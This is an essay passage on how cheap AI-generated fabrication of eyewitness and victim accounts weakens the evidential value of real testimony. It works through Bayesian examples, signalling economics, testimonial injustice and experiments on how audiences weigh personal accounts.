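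The philosopher C. I. Lewis explained in 1946 why agreement between independent witnesses is so persuasive. A witness could tell a great many false stories, so it would be an odd coincidence if several unreliable witnesses told the same one. Lewis compared this coincidence to drawing the only white marble from a large bag several times in a row. He added that this reasoning does not apply to witnesses who have "fudged their stories into agreement".

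Lewis also thought that each report must have some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour disagreed, and held that enough agreement between independent witnesses could establish a story even if each report was worthless on its own. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, proved that Lewis was right, given the two equations above. A worthless report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of 1s gives 1, so agreement among independent fabricators is no evidence, however many there are. If you knew that all three people in the queue were guessing, their agreement would be equally likely whether or not the family was turned away.

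Some reports that fail the independence test still add evidence. David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that opinions which depend on one another can carry extra weight. Suppose a local newspaper telephones the shelter before reprinting accounts from the queue, and so reprints 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. The reprint depends entirely on the original, but it has a further likelihood ratio of 4, and the two together take the odds to 20:9, a probability of 69%. A bot that reposts everything adds no evidence. Huemer (2006), in a review of Olsson's later book *Against Coherence*, says more generally that a second report can count without being independent if it is more likely to match the first when the story is true than when it is false. He adds that anyone who relies on this would have to justify the assumption, and that is hard to do for anonymous posts.

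Readers online seldom know whether three names belong to three people. Olsson remarks that a tiny influence of one report on another weakens their joint effect without cancelling it, which seems right for neighbours who chatted in the queue. A small chance that there was only ever one author costs more. Give each person in the queue a probability of 0.5 of posting if the event happened and 0.1 if it didn't, which keeps the ratio at 5. Three separate people all post with probability 0.125 if it happened and 0.001 if it didn't. One author with three names posts the set with probability 0.5 or 0.1. If there is a 10% chance of a single author, then

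P(three accounts | event) = 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1625

P(three accounts | no event) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109

The ratio falls from 125 to about 15, and belief falls from 93% to 62%. Three separate people would all make the same mistake only one time in a thousand, so if the story is false, it is much more likely that a single author produced all three accounts.

Language models also weaken Lewis's argument about coincidence, because the stories they generate are not random draws. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises Bovens and Hartmann for treating unreliable sources as randomisers, and shows that some of their results change if the sources are systematically biased instead. Two fabricators who have never heard of each other might ask similar models for a story about a mother at a shelter, and both might get a crying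 toddler and a wet blanket. Agreement on details that anyone would expect is therefore poor evidence. Agreement on an unexpected detail, such as the volunteer at the door wearing a cycle helmet, is stronger evidence, provided that neither writer had read the other's account.

### Why the price of a fake matters

People could always invent witnesses, and film studios could fake convincing footage long before deepfakes. Philosophers and economists concerned about the new tools worry mainly that they make fabrication cheaper. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) says that people trust recordings partly because faking them has been expensive and slow.

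Suppose a fake account of the shelter earns its maker £1 for every percentage point by which it raises readers' belief above 10%, and readers have a fair idea of how common fakes are. If a convincing fake costs £30 of somebody's time, faking pays only while belief after reading stays above 40%. Belief falls to that level when the chance of a fake reaches about 7%, and fabricators then have no reason to make more. If a fake costs 50p, they can continue until belief falls to 10.5%, when the chance of a fake is about 90%. Readers' suspicion therefore keeps expensive fakes rare, but it deters people from making nearly free ones only after honest accounts have lost almost all their value.

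The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that a signal of some quality is credible if sending it takes less effort or money for people who have the quality than for people who don't, because then only the former find it worth sending. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, applied this idea to written job applications on Freelancer.com, where people bid for one-off coding jobs. They measured how closely each application was tailored to the job. Before language models came into wide use, tailoring an application better by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when most bids lay between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models came into wide use, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring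 fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success.

Galdin and Silbert then used an economic model, fitted to real data, to simulate the earlier market without the signal. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Workers' overall gains from the market fell by 4%, while employers gained very slightly because they paid lower wages. Readers who can no longer pick out honest testimony get no such compensation.

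Although a job application is a claim about oneself and testimony reports an event, testimony has had something like the difference Spence described, in that faking it took more effort than giving it honestly. The mother only had to remember what happened at the shelter, while a liar had to invent it, keep the details consistent and make them sound like experience. A language model does that work for him in seconds. It helps her much less, because her main difficulties are putting her name to an accusation against people she may meet in the supermarket and going back over a night she would prefer to forget.

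If she expects readers to give her story a 24% chance of being true, she may decide not to post it. George Akerlof described this kind of withdrawal in his 1970 article on the market for "lemons", the American term for bad used cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth £8,000 to a buyer and half £2,000, and buyers can't tell which is which. They will offer about £5,000. An owner who knows her car is good and wouldn't sell it for less than £6,000 will keep it. Soon only bad cars are left, and the price drops to £2,000. Buyers who would have paid £7,000 for a good car can't find one.

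Distrust of witnesses reinforces itself in the same way. If readers' doubts halve the probability that a real mother posts, from 0.5 to 0.25, then the probability that an account appears is 0.4 if the event happened and remains 0.216 if it didn't. A reader's belief in the event after seeing an account drops from 24% to 17%, which gives the next mother even less reason to speak. The comparison with car owners is inexact because they want only the money, whereas some witnesses will speak out of duty or anger however few people believe them. The witnesses who lose most from the discount are not a random selection.

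### Sorting, questioning and corroboration

The resident in these examples treats every account alike and checks none of them, but real hearers can do better. Harris argues that people can protect themselves by paying attention to the channel through which information reaches them, much as parents who have heard rumours of poisoned sweets can still let their children call at houses they trust. If the mother's account appears on a site that keeps fabricators out, its likelihood ratio is 25 again, however many fakes there are elsewhere.

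Questioning the speaker also helps. Say a local reporter telephones the author of every account before publishing it, and nine fakes in ten fail because nobody convincing answers. The effective chance of a fake drops from 0.2 to 0.02:

1 − (0.5 × 0.98) = 0.51

1 − (0.98 × 0.98) = 0.0396

If a reporter checks each account with a phone call that catches nine fakes in ten, the likelihood ratio is about 12.9, and belief after reading a published account is 59%. The call restores most of the evidential value lost to fabrication. But some honest people won't take the call. If half of those who post in good faith refuse, belief after reading a published account falls from 59% to 50%, and the reporter throws out half of the true accounts along with the fakes. The call also won't always catch nine fakes in ten, because a fabricator can now generate a voice to answer it.

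The mother can also offer corroboration, such as a time-stamped photograph of her children outside the shelter door. The fabricator, a stranger to her, cut the likelihood ratio of her account from 25 to 2.78, a factor of nine. To get back to 74%, she needs independent evidence that is nine times as likely if her story is true as if it is false.

Hiring on Freelancer.com is a real example of sorting. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that after an AI tool for writing cover letters arrived there, the correlation between a letter's tailoring and the chance of a callback fell by 52%. The drop was immediate and was largest among experienced employers, who turned to applicants' work histories instead. This was sensible but perhaps not very effective, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers can observe, including reputation on the platform,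 account for only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. Most eyewitnesses, like the flood survivor, have no record to show.

The calculation with the fabricator may also understate how far an account supports belief, because it assumes he is as likely to post when nothing has happened as when something has. Many fabricators follow the news, like a charity that invents survivors only after real floods. If he posts with probability 0.2 after a real incident and 0.05 otherwise, an account supports a belief of 49% that an incident occurred, rather than 24%.

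Some philosophers think the alarm about deepfakes has gone too far. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accepts that deepfakes may produce more false positives but argues, from a richer account of animal signalling than Fallis's, that the threat to knowledge might still be negligible. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, points to the long history of doctored photographs and to the social norms that govern how people make and use recordings. Such norms lower the effective rate of fakes, and where they are strong, the mother's account may lose very little. They give less protection to an anonymous paragraph of text that nobody has checked. All these calculations also assume that the reader knows how common fakes are and adjusts by the right amount, and only experiments can show whether real audiences do so.

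## Why eyewitness and victim accounts are especially exposed

Imagine that two false posts circulate during the flood. One gives the height of the river as three metres when it is nearly five. The other is the invented survivor's story of the kitchen door. The false reading could easily do more harm, because people might rely on it and stay at home. So anyone who thinks made-up witnesses are worse than other falsehoods has to claim that something about eyewitness and victim accounts makes inventions harder to catch, or passes the harm on to people who had no part in them, rather than that each invention does more damage.

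Four arguments support that claim. They are based on the witness's sole access to the event, the downsides of questioning a victim, the suspicion that falls on genuine victims, and witnesses' role in how atrocities are remembered. The argument from suspicion is the strongest. The arguments from access and memory hold only in narrower forms, and the argument about questioning victims fits poorly with the evidence on how people treat them.

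### Events that only the witness saw

1. Often only the witness had access to the event.
2. Nobody can show that a report is false without other evidence about the event.
3. Therefore, an invented report of such an event is harder to expose than a false claim that others can check.

Serious wrongs often have only one witness. Tom Sorell, in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, points out that people often do discreditable things in private, in surroundings they control and away from impartial witnesses. Someone can correct a false report of a river's height by reading the gauge, but nobody can go back to check whether a kitchen door was locked at the time.

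An invented account is attributed to someone who doesn't exist, and a reporter can check that without establishing what happened. If the account describes a flood, for example, the reporter can look for a woman of that name in the flooded streets. This makes an invented survivor easier to expose than a real resident who lies about what happened in her home. The advantage disappears if the account is anonymous, and people who report rape or police violence often have good reasons to withhold their names. The argument therefore holds for anonymous accounts of private events, although a columnist's claim about a minister's secret motives is just as hard to disprove.

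### Recordings as a backstop

Recordings sometimes let other people hear an event they didn't witness. In 2018, a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexually harassing her during an interview. He denied it, but she had recorded him on her phone. When she released the audio, he said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he only ever heard it through his own body, but he soon had to resign.

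Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings help keep witnesses honest. In what she calls acute correction, a recording settles a dispute about something a person has already said. In passive regulation, people speak more truthfully and carefully because they know a camera might have caught the event they are describing. Rini thinks passive regulation matters more because it gives even dishonest people a reason to tell the truth. It makes strangers' reports more trustworthy even when no recording turns up.

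Rini argues that viewers treat recordings as a kind of perception rather than as somebody's word. A painting of the temple at Agrigento once puzzled her because it didn't match her memory of the place. She looked up a photograph and found that the painter had used an impossible viewpoint. Viewers depend much less on a photographer's honesty and skill than on a painter's.

Convincing fakes would remove that advantage. Rini expects a series of "backstop crises", public disputes in which someone dismisses a damaging recording as a deepfake and nobody can settle the matter. She imagines Richard Nixon claiming that software had faked his voice on the tape that ended his presidency. Even if most people disbelieved him, they would have learned that a tape can no longer settle an argument. After enough of these disputes, she thinks, people will treat recordings as just more testimony, and speakers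 will have less reason to worry about being recorded.

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for what a guilty person gains when real evidence can be dismissed as fake. In the passage Rini quotes, they predict that as the public learns how convincing fake video and audio can be, some people will try to escape accountability "by denouncing authoritative video and audio as deep fakes". This can work even if no one has made a fake, as long as the audience has heard of them. Chesney and Citron were writing about recordings, but a man accused in a written post could similarly claim that a chatbot invented his accuser.

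Don Fallis's point that fakes reduce the information a video carries helps explain why that reply can work. Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, illustrate it with a video of a politician taking a bribe. The video is strong evidence only if such a video would rarely exist when no bribe had been taken. As deepfakes spread, viewers who keep trusting videos will form more false beliefs, and those who suspend judgement will miss truths they would otherwise have learned.

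When one person can fabricate both an account and a recording, neither can be used to check the other. In 2016, a reporter said that Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed her arm. The campaign replied that none of the cameras or more than 100 reporters present had captured it, but journalists then found two videos from different angles. Rini explains that the videos were convincing because people assumed nobody could quickly fake one to order. In the shelter example, a fabricator could now support his post with fake footage of a crying toddler at the door. The real mother's video would then add much less support to her account.

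This loss would affect some victims more than others. Rini limits the backstop to public events, because most people don't expect anyone to record what they say at home. A woman whose husband hits her in their kitchen had little backstop to lose, unless she recorded him secretly. The mother turned away from a queue of people with phones had one, as did Black Americans. Rini notes that they have used smartphone videos of police brutality to confront a disbelieving public.

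### Trust in the source

Sorell doubts that recordings ever had such a large role. In his example, Adam leaves a voicemail saying he is working late when he is in a bar. Adam knows he is being recorded, but this does little to keep him honest if he is talking to a casual acquaintance. If the police stop him on the drive home, CCTV footage from the car park may push him towards the truth, though the threat of prosecution probably does more. Sorell concludes that recordings matter for disputed testimony, not for testimony in general. He adds that millions of people have denied or explained away the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which they could watch live on television. He doubts that deepfakes could make such an audience much worse informed.

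Sorell also argues, against Fallis, that many fakes are harmless. An educational film in which a synthetic Franklin Roosevelt does what the real one did misleads nobody about the main events, however many copies exist. Deepfakes of a minor Moldovan actor don't affect a viewer in London who will never think about him.

Habgood-Coote questions whether people's trust in photographs ever rested on the camera. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of ghosts, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" For decades afterwards, newspapers printed pictures that their staff had embellished by hand. Then journalists built a professional identity around reproducing facts, and "fake", once a neutral word for a technique, became an insult. On this view, relying on a photograph is like relying on a thermometer, which works because other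 people design and maintain it properly. More fakes would make videos less reliable but would not make them a different kind of evidence.

Harris adds in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict* that viewers had to judge a video by its source long before deepfakes, since people could already slow footage down, hire a lookalike or lie about where they filmed it.

The sceptics are probably right that recordings will remain good evidence when a trustworthy institution vouches for them, but that helps broadcasters more than victims. A broadcaster may have spent decades earning its reputation, while the flood survivor has none outside her own street. If strangers will only trust a known source, she has to persuade a newspaper or a charity to vouch for her. Sorell's point that recordings matter for disputed testimony offers victims little reassurance, because the people they accuse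 will usually dispute what they say.

### The cost of questioning a victim

1. Questioning someone about a rape or the death of her child can hurt her, and doubting her insults her if she is telling the truth.
2. Audiences therefore question victims less than they question other speakers.
3. Therefore, invented victims are more likely than other inventions to escape detection.

Audiences do not always treat victims gently. Warman (2021), in *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts*, cites research in which many women who told health workers about a partner's violence met with disbelief, blame and critical judgements. He also cites studies reporting that most women experiencing such violence would not volunteer it to a doctor. They might be more willing if they could count on a sympathetic hearing.

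The argument is stronger for audiences who are already sympathetic, such as a charity's donors. Donors do not want to cross-examine a bereaved mother, but they can ask the charity how it found her. The charity can confirm that she exists without making her recount her loss again, so the wish to spare victims is a poor excuse for not checking who they are.

The opposite worry is that too much deference to accusers harms people who have done nothing wrong. Lackey (2018), in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, imagines a woman who reports that an acquaintance raped her during their only sexual encounter, while he says that they had consensual sex several times. Except in very unusual circumstances, neither can simply be misremembering, so believing one means disbelieving the other. Because their honesty is at stake, giving the accuser more credibility than the evidence supports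 takes credibility away from the accused. In some other disagreements, such as whether a restaurant is open, one person can be wrong and still be credible.

Lackey's main example of the harm of excess credibility involves expert witnesses. In 1996, a court convicted Audrey Edmunds of reckless homicide and sentenced her to 18 years in prison. Nobody claimed to have seen her shake the baby in her care, and the case rested on doctors' testimony that bleeding around the brain, bleeding in the retina and brain swelling together could only be caused by shaking. Research from 2001 onwards showed that infections and other illnesses can cause the same three symptoms. A jury that treats a victim's word as beyond question could make a similar mistake.

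An invented accuser is especially unfair to the accused, because he can't question her, and the accusation may hurt him even if few people believe it. Rini reports that in 2018, a Reddit user asked for a fake video of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov with another man. The user wrote that everyone would know it was fake, "but his reputation will be done". Real victims need some protection from suspicion other than a rule of believing every accuser, because under that rule inventing accusers would work just as well however common it became.

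### Suspicion of genuine victims

1. Audiences often can't tell an invented victim from a real one.
2. If they know that inventions are common, it is reasonable for them to believe every such account less.
3. Therefore, inventions take credibility away from real victims, who did nothing to deserve the loss.

In the shelter calculation, belief in the mother's honest account falls from 74% to 24% because a fabricator might have written it. False river readings also make people trust gauges less, but that distrust doesn't harm the gauge. The mother may need to be believed to get an apology or a bed for the night, and she can lose these even if no fake ever deceives anyone.

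Even readers who believe the mother may not know that her story is true, because they could so easily have been fooled. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, compares a genuine video among deepfakes to the only real barn in an area full of fake barn fronts, and suggests that the problem could extend to a reliable speaker among unreliable ones. Experiments have found that non-philosophers are often willing to say that someone looking at the real barn knows it is a barn, so perhaps this problem shouldn't worry the mother much. Readers who don't believe her at all are a bigger concern.

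Whether those readers do her an injustice depends on why they doubt her. Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, argues that a hearer wrongs a speaker in her capacity as a knower when prejudice about her social identity leads the hearer to give her less credibility than she deserves. (She is not the Elizabeth Fricker who defends reductionism.) Her examples include Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, who tells the truth to a jury that can see him only as a liar.

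On this definition, readers who doubt the mother only because of the fabricator do her no injustice. Fricker says that a hearer must match a speaker's credibility to the evidence that she is telling the truth. In the shelter example, 24% matches that evidence, and the readers show no prejudice. McWilliams explains in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice* that Fricker regards testimonial injustice as both epistemically and ethically culpable, and a careful reader is not culpable in either way. If anyone has wronged the mother, it is the fabricator, who made it reasonable to doubt her.

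But fakes also give people an excuse for prejudice. A reader who suspects a fake only when the speaker is a refugee commits the injustice Fricker describes. So does a reader who keeps assuming that women invent rapes, however many cases turn out to be true, because Fricker's definition of a prejudicial stereotype includes resistance to counter-evidence.

Lackey thinks that matching credibility to the evidence isn't enough. She imagines male scientists who judge their female colleagues correctly but overrate themselves and other men, so they still never take a woman's word over a man's, which she calls distributive testimonial injustice. A reader could do the same to the mother by giving her account the 24% credibility the evidence supports while accepting the council's denial without question, because he assumes that officials are more honest than people in shelters. Lackey also holds hearers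 responsible for evidence they should have had. If her daughter is supposed to bring the cat in at night and doesn't check because she is texting, she can't plead ignorance when it gets frostbite. Likewise, a housing officer who could ring the mother shouldn't dismiss her because the internet is full of fakes.

Kristie Dotson (2011) argues in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* that silencing happens when hearers, through harmful ignorance, fail speakers who depend on them. She distinguishes two forms. In testimonial quieting, the audience fails to recognise the speaker as someone who knows what she is talking about. In testimonial smothering, the speaker limits her own testimony to what the audience has shown it can handle.

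Warman sets out Dotson's three conditions for smothering. The testimony must be risky, meaning the audience could easily misunderstand it and come to believe something harmful. The audience must have shown the speaker that it isn't competent to hear the testimony. And this incompetence must come, or seem to come, from harmful ignorance rooted in the audience's social position. For example, Dotson says women of colour sometimes keep quiet about domestic violence because they expect hearers to treat it as proof of a stereotype about African Americans. In an interview for The Feminist Wire's *Feminists We Love*, Dotson traces her interest in silence to the age of 15, when her family became homeless. She tried to tell people what her family needed, but they didn't know how to listen, and eventually she "just stopped talking."

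Synthetic testimony makes quieting easier. Quieting happens when hearers don't even consider someone a possible source of knowledge. For example, a reader who suspects that nobody is behind a post may scroll past without asking whether its author is credible. Lackey suggests that this kind of failure may be the most harmful.

If the mother decides not to post because she expects people to call her a bot, that looks like smothering. It may not meet Dotson's third condition, though, since her readers' doubts could be well informed. Readers can correct doubts that come from their own ignorance or prejudice, but if their doubt is reasonable, she needs fewer fakes or an easier way to prove that she is real.

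### The moral witness

In *The Ethics of Memory* (2002), the philosopher Avishai Margalit defines a moral witness as someone who knows at first hand the suffering an evil regime inflicts and who testifies for a moral purpose. Moral witnesses have usually suffered themselves, or at least taken a personal risk, so a historian who knows the events only from documents doesn't qualify. One of Margalit's examples is the poet Anna Akhmatova, who stood in the prison queues of Leningrad during Stalin's terror. Moral witnesses testify in the hope that somewhere, at some time, a community will listen.

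Margalit's idea supports the following argument:

1. Public memory of atrocities rests on people who were there.
2. Their accounts have a special authority because they suffered or took risks.
3. An invented witness has done neither, but audiences may give the account the same authority.
4. Therefore, invented witnesses corrupt public memory and give deniers an excuse to dismiss real ones.

A few invented testimonies can't undo the evidence that a large atrocity happened, because that evidence also includes graves, official records, perpetrators' confessions and often thousands of separate testimonies. The risk is much greater for a secret prison with six survivors and no remaining files, where one invented inmate could discredit the rest.

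Readers also depend more on witnesses to learn what an atrocity was like, because official records seldom convey it. A language model that has learned from survivors' memoirs might describe hunger in a camp quite accurately. But readers would be wrong to think they were hearing from someone who had been hungry there, and the model has taken none of the risks that give Margalit's witness her authority. The problem will get worse as the last survivors die, because they are the people best placed to notice that an invented account is wrong.

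Faked evidence of atrocities is much older than AI. After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert made pictures of the revolutionaries' crimes, including executions by firing squad. He posed actors, replaced their heads with those of real Communards, and pasted the figures onto photographs of the actual streets. Habgood-Coote recounts that Appert labelled the pictures with dates and the names of the people in them, and that they sold widely as prints and postcards. It isn't clear how many buyers thought the pictures were genuine. In the 1930s, a historian realised the scenes were staged but didn't realise the pictures were montages.

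## Experiments on how much weight first-person accounts carry

Readers who believe the flood survivor's paragraph is genuine might accept that her street flooded, respect her more when she calls for better flood defences, or give money. Experimenters have measured all three kinds of effect, but rarely in the same study, and an account that has a strong effect on one measure can have none on another. Researchers invented many of the speakers in these experiments, so the results also show how invented accounts can affect an audience that believes they are genuine.

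### Mock jurors and eyewitnesses

The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus published the best-known experiment on discredited eyewitnesses in 1974. She gave 150 students a written summary of a trial for robbery and murder at a grocery shop and asked each for a verdict. When the evidence was only circumstantial, 18% voted to convict. In a second version, a shop assistant also testified that he had seen the defendant fire the gun, and 72% voted to convict. In a third, 68% voted to convict even though the defence lawyer showed that the assistant had very poor eyesight, had not been wearing his glasses and could not have seen the robber's face from where he stood.

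A witness who can't see the robber's face is about as likely to pick out an innocent defendant as a guilty one. The testimony therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the third group should have convicted about as often as the first. Loftus's students seemed to ignore a defeater that removed nearly all of the testimony's value as evidence.

Later researchers mostly failed to repeat this result. In experiments by Weinberg and Baron (1982) and Saunders, Vidmar and Hewitt (1983), mock jurors did discount a witness whom the defence had discredited. Chance can't easily explain Loftus's jump from 18% to 68% in groups of 50, but some detail of her case summary might, since her students had only that short text to go on and decided alone. Pearson's textbook chapter *Eyewitness Testimony* still states that an eyewitness's evidence "often overwhelms evidence to the contrary". The experiments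 better support a weaker claim, that an eyewitness whom nobody has discredited makes a conviction much more likely.

Jurors may be worse at spotting a weak witness when nobody points out the weakness. Around 1990, Brian Cutler, Steven Penrod and their colleagues showed mock jurors a videotaped robbery trial and varied ten features of the evidence, including whether the robber wore a disguise and whether the witness said she was 80% or 100% sure. Her stated confidence affected the verdicts, but most of the features that affect a witness's accuracy made little difference.

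Many people endorse this reliance on confidence when asked about it directly. Criminal Legal News describes a 2011 telephone survey of 1,838 people, in which 37.1% agreed that one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict. The researchers also asked 73 memory experts, and none agreed. Most of the public didn't agree either, and those who did might not convict on that basis as jurors.

Psychologists disagree about how much weight to give a witness's confidence. In BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, John Wixted argues that identifications are fairly reliable early on, before anything has contaminated the memory, and that investigators should record how confident the witness is. Loftus thinks he overstates memory's accuracy. On either view, a real witness's confidence might reflect how well she saw. An invented witness is as confident as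 the prompt writer wants her to be, so her confidence carries no information.

### Personal experience and respect

In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021) asked 251 people what would make them respect the opinion of someone who disagreed with them on a moral issue. About 56% mentioned facts and statistics, and 21% mentioned personal experience. But when the researchers gave people actual opponents to judge, personal experience usually earned more respect than facts did.

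In a typical experiment, 177 people read about opponents of their own views on taxes, coal and guns. Some opponents gave a personal reason, such as losing a job to new coal regulations, and others cited facts they had read. Participants respected the opponents with personal reasons more, by 0.38 standard deviations. In a face-to-face test, a research assistant posing as a passer-by talked about gun policy with 153 people in two North Carolina towns and always took the opposite side. Coders who didn't know which kind of argument he had used judged that people treated him as more rational, and with more respect, when he argued from experience.

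The size of the effect is uncertain. The article gives a pooled estimate of 1.86 (Hedges' g, roughly a number of standard deviations), but most of the individual experiments found differences of 0.3 to 1. The two that used large, representative samples of Americans found differences of about 0.3 and 0.4, which are probably better estimates. The effect may be smaller still in real arguments. In 137 television interviews in which CNN hosts questioned conservatives or Fox News hosts questioned liberals, hosts treated guests who shared personal experiences as slightly more rational, but didn't treat them with significantly more respect.

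Not every personal experience increases respect. An opponent who held his view on guns because his business had gone bankrupt earned no more respect than one who cited facts. Opponents earned more respect for experiences of harm, such as having to protect their family from an intruder, than for harmless ones, such as taking a firearm safety course. Respect also depended on whose experience it was. In an experiment with 408 people, average respect was 5.08 for opponents who had suffered harm themselves, 4.66 for those with a friend or relative who had suffered, and 4.21 for those who had only read about it. The gap between the first and last groups is about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

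That experiment is probably the closest we have to a measure of what a writer can gain from a false attribution. A charity volunteer who wrote honestly, "I've read about women who were trapped by the water," would be in the lowest group. If he wrote as one of those women, he would move to the highest group without having any more evidence.

Kubin and colleagues think personal experience earns respect because it is hard to dispute. To test this, they had 508 people read about a disagreement, either over a moral issue such as guns or over something trivial such as which blender to buy. People doubted a speaker most when he used facts to argue against them on a moral issue. In disagreements about blenders, and when the speaker was on their side, facts earned as much respect as experience.

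In another experiment, 1,412 people rated an ordinary person's experience of immigration as truer (4.77 on average) than the findings of a scientist who had studied immigration policy (4.47) or facts cited by an ordinary person (3.75). Participants considered the scientist just as rational as the person with the experience, and respected the scientist only slightly less. One explanation for the higher truth rating is that people can counter a study by citing another, but have no comparable reply to someone who says what happened to her. If so, audiences trust personal accounts partly because they are hard to dispute, which also makes fabricated ones hard to expose.

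Kubin and colleagues also asked whether the advantage extends to speakers whom audiences often disbelieve. They had 1,897 people read about a Black woman who disagreed with them about guns. Their average respect for her was 5.40 when she gave a personal experience, 5.05 when she gave facts and 4.70 when she gave no reason. However, the researchers note that they didn't test accounts of racism or sexism, which an audience might have more motive to reject.

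None of this shows that a personal account changes anyone's mind. Kubin and colleagues deliberately left persuasion aside, and a later experiment suggests that they were right to treat it separately. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) describes a system built for an American school district that was redrawing its catchment areas. A language model combined comments from several parents, pupils or staff into a story with a single first-person narrator. Each story was a composite like one a charity might make from five interviews, except that it linked to the original comments.

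The researchers then rewrote some of the stories and showed them to 198 parents from elsewhere in the United States. Stories that focused on experiences scored 3.72 out of 5 for respect and 3.64 for trust, compared with 3.29 and 3.26 for stories that focused on opinions. But parents who read about experiences were no more likely to change their position on redrawing school boundaries. A model had written both kinds of story, so the differences in respect and trust don't depend on a real person telling the story, though they seem to depend partly on readers believing that there is one. When the researchers revealed that AI had written the stories, many parents didn't mind, but some were upset or felt scammed, especially those who had read the stories about experiences.

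People in the school district were mostly more relaxed about the method. They knew how many comments the district had to summarise and that humans had reviewed the stories. One father still objected that "we've just created an avatar parent". The stories linked to the original comments, but when the researchers checked 20 stories, they judged the citations correct only 55% of the time.

### Anecdotes, statistics and medical choices

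Researchers have also compared anecdotes with statistics in many experiments on persuasion, with mixed results. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, combined 61 papers to find out why. They concluded that anecdotes are more persuasive when people are emotionally engaged, for instance because a threat is severe, the issue concerns health or the outcome affects them personally. They also found that statistics are more persuasive in the opposite cases, when people are less engaged.

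Booth (2020) overstated this research in *UTA study*, a university press release, by writing that people "tune out facts" in medical emergencies. Evidence can be less influential than an anecdote and still have some influence. The 61 papers also differ in many ways besides how emotional their subjects are, so emotion may not fully explain the pattern. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), a meta-analysis of environmental messages, is broadly consistent with the pattern. Narratives reliably increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics depended more on circumstances.

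Stories also have an advantage that grows with time. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023), in *Stories, statistics, and memory*, show that people recall stories more easily than statistics. In their experiments, the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73% within a day, while the effect of a story faded by only 32%. An experiment that measures beliefs immediately after people read the evidence will therefore understate the advantage of stories.

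Freling and colleagues would expect anecdotes about health to be persuasive, and doctors have a particular reason to worry about this because leaflets and videos that help patients choose a treatment often include testimonials from earlier patients. In 2001, Peter Ubel, Christopher Jepson and Jonathan Baron tested the effect of such testimonials on people waiting for jury service in Philadelphia. They asked people to imagine having angina and choosing between bypass surgery, which worked for 75% of patients, and balloon angioplasty, a less invasive procedure that worked for 50%. Everyone saw those figures, along with testimonials from invented patients.

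When the made-up testimonials matched the success rates, with three happy bypass patients for every unhappy one, 44% chose surgery. When there was one happy and one unhappy patient for each treatment, only 30% did, even though the same questionnaire gave the success rate of bypass surgery as 75% and the testimonials were no reason to revise that figure. The decision was hypothetical, and someone facing real surgery would presumably ask more questions, but the experiment shows that the ratio of good to bad testimonials can mislead people even when every testimonial is plausible.

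A language model can easily produce testimonials in any proportion. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes tests in which researchers got models to write false health messages for particular groups, with fabricated testimonials from patients and clinicians. The review rightly treats the effect of such messages on readers as a separate question. The angina experiment gives some reason to expect an effect, though its participants had no cause to wonder whether a machine had written the testimonials.

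### Giving to a named victim

Charities have long believed that donors give more to a single named person than to a large number of anonymous ones, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, found that the effect appeared even when people learned nothing personal about the victim. In their field study, people gave more towards housing for a needy family when told that the charity had already selected the family than when told that it was about to select one.

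In the most influential demonstration, from 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 to complete a survey, then invited them to donate some of the money to fight hunger in Africa. In one of the experiments, people who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. If that result held generally, a charity would have a strong incentive to tell one person's story, real or invented, and leave out the statistics.

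Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the study with about a thousand people in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and found no sign of the effect. According to the entry *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's replication database, they estimated that identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation, with a 95% confidence interval reaching only 0.3%.

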